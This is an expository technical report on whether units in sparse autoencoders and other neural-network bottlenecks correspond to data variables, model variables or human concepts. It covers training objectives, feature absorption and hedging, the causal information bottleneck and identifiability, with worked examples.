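# Whether sparse bottleneck features in neural networks correspond to causal or semantic variables

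## What is claimed when a feature is called a variable

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The numbers that the units hold while the network processes an input are called activations. A layer can have thousands of activations, and ordinary training does not label them.

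A sparse bottleneck must pass information through few units. It can be a layer of the network or a second model that researchers later train on the network's activations. Because there are so few units, people often interpret them as variables, such as air pressure or whether a text is in French. Calling a unit a variable can mean at least three different things, and whether it is correct depends on which one is meant.

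### Few units in use

A hypothetical network forecasts storms from two hundred instrument readings, which pass through a middle layer of sixteen units. During training, a penalty permanently shuts off fourteen of those units, so all the information the forecast uses must pass through the remaining two. People may then ask what those two units are, and give answers such as "pressure and humidity."

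In this picture, the same two units are used for every day of the year. *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) reports a real case in a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of noisy numbers and rebuilds the input from them. The model had 16 such numbers for images of digits but used only 8 of them after training, and zeroing the other 8 left the generated digits indistinguishable from before. *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization* (De Boom, Wauthier and colleagues, 2020) prunes units during training, using a gate (a learned on-off switch) for each unit and a preset limit on the reconstruction error. According to *ARD-VAE* (2025), all inputs share one vector of gates in that method, so a unit is used either for the whole dataset or not at all.

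Other bottlenecks select which units to retain separately for each input. An ordinary autoencoder compresses by having fewer units than its input has dimensions. A sparse one can have more, as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) explains, provided that only a few are nonzero on any given input. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 units, of which between 15 and 45 were active on an average input. A unit that is inactive on one input may be essential for the next, so only a unit that never activates has been permanently removed. Retaining a unit for the whole dataset is evidence that it carries something useful enough to keep permanently, while its activity on one input is evidence that it helps to describe that input.

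### Three things "this is the pressure unit" can mean

Suppose one of the two surviving units rises and falls with air pressure. Someone who says that the unit *is* the pressure variable may mean that it matches a **data variable**, a variable in the process that generated the data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write such a process as one equation per hidden variable, Zⱼ = mⱼ(parents of Zⱼ, noise), followed by an unknown function that turns the variables into what the learner observes, X = g(Z). The claim is that the unit equals one of the Zⱼ, perhaps after rescaling. The problem of identifiability is whether data can settle such a claim.

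The speaker may instead mean that the unit is a **model variable**, a quantity inside the network whose value can be changed by intervention with a predictable effect on the output. This is a claim about the forecasting network, and it could be true even if its weather forecasts were all wrong.

The speaker may instead mean a **semantic variable**, a concept that a person can name and recognise in new cases. A network might contain plenty of structure that fails this test but is not noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have any natural description in human terms.

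The literature's vocabulary makes these claims easy to confuse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions of "feature" (any function of the input, a property people can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron) and tentatively favoured the last. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict its concept and to be causally relevant to it, so calling something a feature already implies that it has passed a test. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature as a subspace of the representation and leave whether it means anything to further evidence. A definition that assumes less is safer, so this report uses "feature" to mean one unit of a sparse representation together with its direction in the space of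 activations. What a feature corresponds to, if anything, is a separate claim.

"Causal variable" has a similar trap in it, since the cause in question could be a cause of storms or a cause of forecasts.

### Seeing a low barometer and setting one

Philosophers have long used the barometer to distinguish causes from mere signs. In Papineau's (1978) version, rain would have followed the drop in pressure even if the barometer had not fallen. Suppose, for example, that the pressure is low on half of all days, the barometer agrees with the pressure 95% of the time, and storms occur with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is high.

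Someone who looks at the barometer and finds it low can be 95% sure that the pressure is low, so

P(storm | barometer low) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

After a high reading the same sum gives 0.14. As a predictor, the barometer is excellent.

Now let someone push the needle down by hand. Pushing it does nothing to the air, which is still at low pressure with probability 0.5. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(·) for this kind of act: it sets a variable to a value, cuts the variable off from whatever normally determines it, and leaves the rest of the system as it was. Hence

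P(storm | do(barometer low)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Forcing the barometer needle up or down leaves the probability of a storm at 0.5, whereas seeing a low reading instead of a high one changes it by 0.72. Setting the pressure itself, if that were possible, would change the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention is a suitably external causal process and need not involve human action.

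A unit in a network that stores the barometer reading predicts storms well but does not cause them. It may still cause the network's forecasts. If the output layer uses that unit, overwriting it changes the forecast every time, so the unit is a model variable even though the network relies on a sign of storms rather than a cause. Correlation can also mislead within the network. A unit can correlate with the output only because it copies another unit that affects the output, and then overwriting the copy does not change the output.

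The do-notation carries over to activations with little change. Joshi and colleagues write do(h := h̃) to mean replacing the representation h at some layer with a chosen value while the rest of the computation runs as usual. Their example is refusal, when a chatbot declines to answer. One may report that refusal is decodable from a layer if its activations predict refusal, and that replacing those activations affects how often the model refuses if this was observed, for the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism. The two most common edits to a single feature are ablation, which sets it to zero, and steering, which adds or strengthens it.

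### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A single unit in an ordinary network often holds more than one quantity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more variables than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

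Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five input variables in two dimensions. When the variables were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each variable was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. When one variable is on at strength 1, the activation measured along the five directions is 1 for that variable, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU leaves only the right variable, at 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this trade-off in general terms, with a nonlinear decoder suppressing the interference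 but also shrinking the true values. But when two variables that are not neighbours are both on at strength 1, their sum points exactly along the direction of the variable between them, at strength 0.62. The activation is then the same as if that variable alone were on at 0.62. Sparsity makes this confusion rare enough to tolerate. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than the plane, since the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

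If a layer stores variables this way, its neurons are the wrong units to read, and one wants the directions instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find them. It is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and it has an encoder, a sparse code and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each unit in a large dictionary,

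fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ,

where Wₑ is a matrix of weights and b and bₑ are constant offsets. Most of the strengths come out at zero, and the list of them is the sparse code. The decoder gives each unit a fixed direction dᵢ and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

In its basic form, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the code. For the pentagon, it would ideally learn five units, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart, using only points in the plane.

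Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units. They had first tried making the language model's own activations sparse. That removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

There were good reasons for optimism about the SAE. An old hypothesis holds that many natural variables are sparse, meaning absent far more often than present. The toy models had shown that networks can store sparse variables as overlapping directions, and compressed sensing shows that a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a much shorter one if most of the long list is zero. There was also a reason to expect the SAE to find the network's own variables rather than just a tidy description of its activations. Bricken and colleagues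 worried that more powerful dictionary-learning methods might find structure that the network cannot access. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the network's own layers, so the network could plausibly extract whatever the SAE can. But SAE training does not test whether later layers actually use a given feature, because the objective includes the activations and nothing downstream of them. Bricken and colleagues pointed this out and considered it an advantage, because downstream effects could then serve as a check.

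*Towards Monosemanticity* sets three criteria for a good decomposition: people can say when each feature is active, the feature's effects on later computation fit that description, and the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. The paper is agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though it leans towards the former because similar features recur in different models.

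Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give this hope a more exact form in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations are exact sparse sums over a well-behaved dictionary, and inputs combine its entries richly enough, then no other equally economical dictionary fits. These are strong assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simple case where they fail. When two variables always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone cannot separate them.

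### Each claim without the others

A feature can satisfy any one of the three claims and fail the other two.

A feature can match a data variable and still fail a test of being a model variable, as an experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows. A small network compressed 32 random numbers, each zero 95% of the time, into 8 dimensions and kept 22 of them. These are planted variables, meaning that Bal built them into the data and their true values are known, but they have no meaning to people. Bal trained SAEs on the 8 dimensions and looked for decoder directions that lined up with the 22 variables. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features never fired when their variable was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a good one. Some of these silent features matched their variable's direction almost perfectly. Ablating a unit that is already at zero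 changes nothing, so these features fail the ablation test of being model variables. Bal also found that forcing a silent unit on can still change the output, so ablation and steering results need to be reported separately. One could reasonably object that a silent unit does not represent its variable in the first place, which is a reason not to score matches by direction alone.

The best example of something that is only a model variable comes from ordinary language models rather than from a sparse code. A few activations in these models are enormous and hardly vary with the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports edits to these values in two sizes of LLaMA2. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts that setting them to zero severely degrades performance, while replacing them with their average over many inputs does no significant harm.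 *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) adds that, in Qwen3-4B, their direction also stays the same across inputs. The network therefore depends heavily on a quantity that is practically constant, and so does not track a variable in the data or signal the presence of a concept.

In the weather example, a feature could be a semantic variable without being a causal one. Suppose the records come from a process whose only variables are pressure and humidity, and a feature fires on dry days with high pressure. People would readily call it "picnic weather" and could pick out next month's picnic days. But the process has no such variable, only pressure and humidity, which the feature combines. If the output layer gives the feature no weight, deleting it changes no forecast. Real features come close to this. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts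 and Functions* that SAE features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects on the output. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) concludes that a feature's human-readable label need not capture its computational role. A good description predicts when a feature will be active, but doesn't establish how the feature affects the output.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to check first what the training objective rewarded the bottleneck for keeping, and whether the data and assumptions could have fixed the variables at all, since either check can rule out a claim before anyone runs an experiment. If both answers are favourable, the next step is to use data with planted variables to measure recovery directly, then ask whether a bottleneck trained for prediction reveals causal links, and then intervene on features whose true counterparts are known. Trained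 networks come after that, because nobody knows their true variables and the evidence has to come from interventions and from repeating the training with other seeds and sizes. Naming a feature belongs late in the sequence because names are easy to supply. The final steps are to ask how much a compressed representation explains and to decide what one may report.

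## What the bottleneck was rewarded for keeping

Training a sparse bottleneck lowers the sum of two terms, the error in reconstructing or predicting a target and a penalty on the units in use. A unit survives if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Neither term measures whether a unit corresponds to a causal or semantic variable, so survival is evidence of that only if the code with the lowest total loss happens to use the true variables. Whether it does depends on exactly what the penalty applies to.

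### A price on strength

The basic SAE has an L1 penalty, which is a price on the total strength of the code:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and λ is the weight on the penalty. Each unit's direction must have length 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and make the code no sparser.

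The L1 penalty makes units fire too weakly, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an activation contains one variable at strength a, exactly along the direction of one unit. If the unit fires at strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a variable at strength 1 comes out at 0.9, and a variable weaker than 0.1 disappears. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) measured shrinkage in SAEs trained on language models and found that reconstructions were systematically too small, increasingly so at higher λ. When a unit in an L1 SAE is active, its direction therefore reduces reconstruction error by enough to outweigh the penalty, but its strength underestimates how much of the variable is there. When the unit is inactive, the variable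 may still be present.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed the distortion by giving the encoder two outputs per unit, one for whether the unit is on and one for how strongly:

f̃ᵢ(x) = 1[πᵢ(x) > 0] · ReLU(mᵢ(x)).

The first factor is a gate, equal to 1 if πᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. Both π and m read the activation along the same direction, but each has its own scale and offset. The penalty applies only to the gate's side:

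L = ‖x − x̂(f̃)‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(πᵢ) + ‖x − x̂(ReLU(π))‖².

The last term is needed because an on-off step has no slope for gradient descent to follow. It trains the gate values to reconstruct the activation on their own through a frozen copy of the decoder, so that they learn to detect what is present.

In language models of up to 7 billion parameters, the gated SAEs had practically no shrinkage and needed about half as many active units for a comparable reconstruction. It is less clear whether their units were easier to understand. Raters who did not know which kind of SAE a unit came from scored its interpretability as 0, 1 or 2, and the gated units scored 0.13 higher on average, with an interval from 0 to 0.26. The L1 penalty still applies to the gate values, so this design corrects the strength of an active unit without changing the criterion for activating it.

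### A limit on the number of units

A top-k SAE does not penalise strength. It computes the strength of every unit, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises only the reconstruction error. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) mostly used the batch version, which keeps the b × k largest strengths in a batch of b inputs. A complicated input can then have more active units than a simple one, and the average number of active units per input can be a fraction such as 1.8. A unit in a top-k SAE is active because its strength ranks among the largest, so it might be set to zero at the same strength if other units were stronger.

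The gates that De Boom and colleagues put on a variational autoencoder also limit a number of units, but once for the whole dataset. Their objective is

L = KL + Σⱼ νⱼ + λ(E‖x − g(z ⊙ ν)‖² − τ).

Each gate νⱼ is 0 or 1 and multiplies one number of the code z before the decoder g uses it, so the sum is the number of open gates, called the L0 norm. KL is the usual penalty that keeps the code close to a standard bell curve, and τ is the largest reconstruction error that the experimenter will accept. In this formula, training adjusts λ, raising it while the error is above τ and lowering it afterwards, so gates close only when the error can rise without exceeding τ. Since a count has no slope either, each gate is opened or closed at random during training, with an adjustable probability. The method runs the decoder with two random sets of gate values, compares the errors and adjusts the probabilities.

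De Boom and colleagues had good reason to count open gates instead of using an L1 penalty. An L1 penalty can make a gate tiny without stopping it from carrying information, because later weights can grow to compensate.

How many units survive depends on the error limit τ. For handwritten digits, 27 of 32 gates stayed open under the strictest limit and 2 under the loosest, at which point a reconstructed 7 looked like a 1. A second dataset contained white shapes that vary in five ways: shape, size, rotation and two coordinates. A loose limit left 3 gates open and produced blurred circles in the right places. These results suggest that the three gates may encode size and the two coordinates, though the paper calls this line of reasoning far from a rigorous proof. Under a much stricter limit, 13 gates were still open after 200,000 training batches and 10 after 400,000, although the images vary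 in only five ways. A unit is retained because the decoder needs it to stay under a particular error limit after a certain amount of training, so the number of retained units is a poor guide to the number of underlying variables.

Training for reconstruction can still produce sensible groups of units. Ho, Zhao and Wandelt (2023), in *Information-Ordered Bottlenecks for Adaptive Semantic Compression*, trained an autoencoder to perform well at every bottleneck width by adding up its performance with only the first unit open, with the first two open, and so on. On images of two discs, the first disc appeared in the reconstructions at about three units and the second at about six. This grouping makes sense because two coordinates and a radius are enough to specify a disc, but it doesn't show that any one of the first three units represents the radius.

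### Why the cheapest code can have the wrong variables

Suppose 70 inputs to a language model mention an animal, and 20 of these animals are dogs. The model stores "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular directions, each at strength 1, so a cat's activation contains only the "animal" direction and a dog's contains both.

An SAE with one unit for each variable reconstructs all of this perfectly. Its "animal" unit fires 70 times and its "dog" unit 20 times, for a total of 90 activations. Another SAE has a unit that fires for every animal except dogs, and a "dog" unit whose direction is the sum of the "animal" and "dog" directions. It also has zero error but uses only 50 + 20 = 70 activations.

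The L1 penalty sums activation strengths rather than counting activations, so the saving is smaller. Because the second SAE's "dog" direction must have length 1, it has to activate at √2 to rebuild a dog. The total is 50 + 20√2 ≈ 78.3.

| Units in the SAE | Error | Activations | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" and "dog" | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| "animal except dogs" and "dog, including animal" | 0 | 70 | 78.3 |

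Either way, the second SAE has the lower loss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this effect feature absorption, because the specific unit absorbs the direction of the general one. Let δ be the share of the "animal" direction that the "dog" unit has absorbed. The paper proves that as δ rises from 0 (the correct code) to 1 (full absorption), reconstruction stays perfect while the sparsity cost falls steadily. In the proof, the "dog" direction grows longer as it absorbs more. If its length stays at 1, the cost in the example is 50 + 20(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)), which also falls steadily, from 90 to 78.3. Gradient descent that starts at the true variables will therefore move away from them.

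One toy experiment used four variables with perpendicular directions, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the variables were independent, a sparse autoencoder with four units recovered all of them. With everything else unchanged, the second variable was then allowed to occur only with the first. The unit for the first variable no longer fired when the second was present, and the unit for the second pointed along the sum of both directions. The other two variables were unaffected.

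Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the second variable occurred without the first 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the first unit fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both variables were present. Absorption also occurred with top-k selection in a larger toy model with 12 variables. When absorption keeps one unit inactive, another can be among the k active units instead, which lowers the error elsewhere.

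Absorption is hard to notice by looking at examples. Someone who inspects the inputs that activate the "animal" unit will see 50 animals and nothing else, and will probably call it the animal unit, but that name is wrong on 20 inputs missing from the list. *A is for Absorption* describes a real case in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One SAE unit fired on almost every word that starts with S, but not on "short," although the model could name that word's first letter. Instead, a unit for the word "short" was active. It pointed only weakly along the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly as the S unit normally would, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Ablating this unit had by far the largest effect on the model's answer about the first letter, but ablation had little effect once the researchers had removed the S direction from the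 unit.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds that others had published, and more of it in wider or sparser SAEs. The paper's measure counts only clear cases, in which the general unit does not activate at all and a single other unit dominates, so it probably underestimates absorption.

### Red triangles

The same reduction in the L1 penalty is possible without any hierarchy. If colours and shapes occur together, a composed feature for "red triangle" can replace separate units for "red" and "triangle", so that one unit fires instead of two. If the directions for "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular, the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41.

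*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* uses the smallest version of this data, which has four variables. Two can stand for colours and two for shapes, and each example has one colour and one shape. A toy network squeezed the four variables into two dimensions, with the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on those two dimensions mostly learned the diagonals, which represent the four colour-shape pairs. Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one had any unit for a true variable. Changing the learning rate and the sparsity penalty over a hundredfold range did not help much, nor did adding a penalty on overlapping directions.

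One can object that the pairs are the right answer here. If red never appears without a shape, "red triangle" describes the data at least as naturally as "red" does, as the post acknowledges. The post addresses this objection with an experiment in which 75% of inputs contained a single variable and only 25% contained a pair. More of the SAEs then found true variables, but many still learned pairs.

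The penalty alone can't explain that last result. If all strengths are 1, a dictionary of true variables incurs a penalty of 2 on a pair and 1 on a single variable, for an average of 1.25 in this mixture. A dictionary of pairs incurs 1.41 on both, since it has to rebuild "red" from "red triangle" and "red square," whose shape parts cancel. It would have the lower average penalty only if pairs made up more than about 41% of the inputs. Some of these SAEs may therefore have converged to a worse solution than the best available. The number of possible pairs also matters. Two colours and two shapes make four pairs, as many as there are variables, while five colours and three shapes would make fifteen pairs from eight variables. According to the post, true variables should be favoured when there are many more pairs than variables.

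### One unit for two variables

Absorption requires a dictionary with room for both variables. If the SAE in the animal example has only one unit, pointing it at "animal" leaves the "dog" part of 20 inputs unexplained, for a total squared error of 20. Turning the unit about 19 degrees towards "dog" lowers the total to 13.0, and the unit still fires 70 times. The reconstruction of every cat now includes a small "dog" component, but the error on dogs falls by more than the error on cats rises.

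Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging* and studied it with two planted variables and an SAE with one unit. When the variables were independent, the unit learned the first one correctly. When the second could occur only with the first, the unit mixed in about a quarter as much of the second. When the two were only positively correlated, a strong enough L1 penalty removed the mixing. When they were negatively correlated, the unit included a negative amount of the second variable, and a stronger penalty made no difference. In both correlated cases, an SAE with two units learned the true variables.

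Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and absorption from the pressure to be sparse, and the usual remedy for one makes the other worse. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs were proposed to reduce absorption. They require the first few units to reconstruct the activation on their own, but these units are in effect a very narrow SAE, and *Feature Hedging* shows that they hedge more.

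To measure hedging in language models, the same paper adds 64 new units to a trained SAE, continues training, and checks how far the old units' directions move along the new ones. If the old units had contained only their own variables, their directions would not have moved this way. In Gemma-2-2B, the movement was much smaller in wider SAEs but did not reach zero even with 65,536 units.

A dictionary can have enough units but be limited to using too few at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 50 variables, of which an average of 11 were active per input, and limited a batch top-k SAE to 5. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built by hand from the 50 true directions, with the same limit, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting error against the number of active units, and the correct dictionary would look worse on that plot than one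 in which every unit was a mixture of variables.

In a smaller model with five variables, two of them active on average, they started training at the true solution with a limit of 1.8 active units, and training moved away from it. They also prove that the true dictionary is not a local minimum when the limit is too low. The SAEs learned the variables exactly when the limit matched the true number. With too high a limit, many units were still correct, but others were mixtures of variables. They therefore recommend setting the limit to the true number, and they argue that most SAEs in common use have too few active units. That argument is less certain than the toy results, because nobody knows the true number for a language model. They estimate it from how much the decoder's directions overlap, which was lowest at the true number in the toy models.

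### Rewarding prediction

The methods so far rebuild their own input. A bottleneck in a forecasting network has a separate target, and the classic objective for that case is the information bottleneck. Let X be the input, Y the target and T a compressed summary computed from X (many papers call it Z). Training minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term measures the size of the summary, the second measures its relevance to the target Y, and β sets how many bits of size one bit of relevance offsets. The summary therefore keeps information only if it predicts Y well enough to offset the size it adds.

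Mutual information depends only on how often things occur together, not on why they do. The barometer reading from the earlier example carries about 0.42 bits of information about storms, but a reading set by forcing the needle would carry none. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (Tamim, 2026) gives the example of a drug trial in which healthier patients choose to take the drug. A bottleneck will keep signs of good health because they predict recovery, whether or not the drug works.

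Predictors of this kind can fail when circumstances change. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) simulated a target with a few causes and a large block of proxies, which depend on the same causes but don't affect the target. The proxies rose with the target in the training data but fell as it rose in the test data. A bottleneck with access to all the variables had a typical error of 10.03, compared with 1.02 for one limited to the target's Markov blanket (its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects).

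This example somewhat understates how well the information bottleneck can work. The inputs included the true causes, and the proxies add no information once those causes are known, so with unlimited data the best summary would leave the proxies out. Javidian proves this for linear models with Gaussian noise. The collapse probably came from estimating the summary from limited data in which causes and proxies were hard to tell apart.

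More data doesn't help when the common cause is missing from the inputs. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, constructed a case that is small enough to check by hand. The target is

Y = W + (X₁ + X₂) · N.

W is 0 or 3 and N is 0 or 1, each with equal probability. The inputs X₁ and X₂ are fair coins, except that X₁ is always 1 when X₂ = 1 and W = 3. The inputs affect Y only through their sum, X₁ + X₂. When we observe X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1, W must be 0, so Y averages 0.5. Observing X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0 gives no information about W, and Y averages 2. If someone sets the inputs by hand, Y averages 2 for both combinations.

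A summary with three possible values should therefore store the sum and treat these two combinations alike. The ordinary information bottleneck separated them and grouped the first with X₁ = X₂ = 0, which is reasonable for predicting Y but wrong as a guide to changing it.

The causal information bottleneck of Simoes and colleagues keeps the first term and replaces the second:

I(X;T) − β I_c(Y | do(T)).

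The new term is the number of bits by which setting T, as opposed to seeing it, reduces uncertainty about Y. Since T is only a summary, there is no physical dial for it, and the paper has to define what setting it means. To set T to t is to choose one of the inputs that the summary maps to t and to set X to that input:

p(y | do(t)) = Σₓ p*(x | t) p(y | do(x)).

The weights p*(x | t) come from the summary and a chosen distribution over possible interventions, which the paper takes to be uniform.

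In the example above, this version found the sum in 98% of runs. It also found the right summary in 95% of runs on a simulation of four mouse mutations and body weight, where a mouse's strain affects both. One mutation has no effect on weight, and another only protects against the combined effect of the other two. The ordinary bottleneck never found the right summary in either case. For the mice, its summary depended on the mutation that has no effect and missed the protective effect. In a third simulation, which had no confounding, the two methods agreed.

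The improvement requires the effect of setting X, p(y | do(x)), to be known already or computable from the data, which the ordinary bottleneck does not need. In these experiments it was computable because the method also had access to a variable that accounts for all the non-causal association between X and Y (W in the first case, the strain in the second). The effect can be computed separately for each value of that variable and then averaged. Simoes and colleagues need only the effects of setting X, not a full causal graph, so Tamim's claim that the causal version is undefined without a graph is too strong. But it still takes causal knowledge to know that the chosen variable accounts for all the non-causal association.

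Even then, the bottleneck keeps a summary that is useful for controlling one chosen target. Simoes and colleagues don't assume that hidden variables generated the data or try to find any. In their example, the right answer is the sum X₁ + X₂, although the simulated process contains no separate variable with that value.

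## Whether the variables could be recovered at all

Even if training finds the code with the lowest possible loss, its units can still be the wrong variables, because a different set of variables may fit the same data equally well. The variables are identifiable if the data and a list of assumptions together determine them, up to ambiguities stated in advance. If they are not identifiable, neither more data of the same kind nor a better optimiser will help.

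### Grades of identifiability

Some ambiguities are harmless. It doesn't matter whether the pressure unit comes first or second, or whether it measures pressure in millibars or inches of mercury. Others are more serious. Let P and H be the pressure and humidity in the storm example, and suppose that a bottleneck of two units recovers them up to one of these ambiguities:

| Recovered up to | The two units could hold | What one may read |
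|---|---|---|
| Order and scale | 3H and 0.5P | Each unit is one variable |
| Order and a separate invertible function per variable | H³ and log P | Each unit is one variable, on an unknown scale |
| A linear map | P + H and P − H | The pair holds both variables, but neither unit has to be one |
| Any invertible map | The length and angle of an arrow drawn to the point (P, H) | Only which inputs the pair tells apart |

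Only the first two grades allow reading a single unit as a variable. With a linear map, pressure is still present as a direction, since the average of the two units is P. Someone with a few labelled pressure readings could find that direction, but the units alone don't identify it. With an arbitrary invertible map, there may be no such direction.

These grades concern data variables. A unit that holds P + H can still be a model variable.

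### A rotation that no data can detect

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent variables that each follow a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables,

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

u₁ and u₂ each have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂.

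Now suppose that the world produces observations x = g(z). A second model can start from u, turn it back into z and then apply g, so it produces the same observations with the same probabilities. Likelihood is how probable a model makes the data, so it is equal for the two models and cannot be used to choose between the axes of z and those of u.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem isn't special to Gaussians. Their theorem concerns two or more independent variables with a density, so that p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ). It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, while

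∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j.

The second condition means that every new variable depends on every old one. If a learner's units match z perfectly, they are completely mixed with respect to f(z), and the learner cannot determine which of the two generated the data.

One such function takes two independent variables that are uniform between 0 and 1. It stretches each variable to follow a bell curve, rotates the pair, and squeezes each result back to the range from 0 to 1. Every step is one-to-one, and the two results are again uniform and independent.

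The theorem rules out unsupervised recovery only in a specific setting, though people sometimes cite it more broadly. The learner sees only samples of x, without labels or other hints, and the mapping from variables to observations can be any function. If the mapping must be linear and the independent variables are not Gaussian, linear independent component analysis can identify them. The theorem also assumes that the variables are independent, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that assumption.

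The theorem's density requirement matters most for sparse bottlenecks. A variable that is exactly zero on 90% of inputs has no density, and no one-to-one function can give it a bell-curve distribution. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the sparse variables that SAEs are meant to find, and an SAE's decoder is also linear. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) argues more generally that real data may have structure the theorem ignores, which may lead some methods to converge naturally to the true variables.

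The methods of the time did not reliably recover the variables. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, using six methods on seven image datasets whose true variables were known. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels.

### What sparsity adds

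Now let z₁ and z₂ be sparse and independent. Each is zero on 90% of inputs and has a continuously varying strength, which may be negative, on the other 10%. Suppose a learner's objective favors codes with few active units.

On the true axes, the average number of active units per input is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. On axes turned by 45 degrees, either z₁ or z₂ alone makes both u₁ and u₂ nonzero. When both variables are active, a turned unit is zero only if the variables' strengths cancel exactly, which has probability zero. Both turned units are therefore active whenever at least one variable is, which happens on 1 − 0.9² = 19% of inputs, so the average is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. The preference for few active units now selects the true axes.

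If the two variables always fire together, on the same 10% of inputs, both choices of axes use 0.2 units on average, so the average no longer favors the true axes. In general, if both variables are active on a share c of inputs, the turned axes use 2(0.1 − c) more units on average than the true axes. All the evidence for the true axes therefore comes from inputs on which only one variable is active.

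The result also depends on the variables firing at varying strengths. If the two variables always fired together at equal strength, u₂ would always be zero and u₁ alone would be enough. The turned axes would then need only 0.1 active units on average, making them the sparser code.

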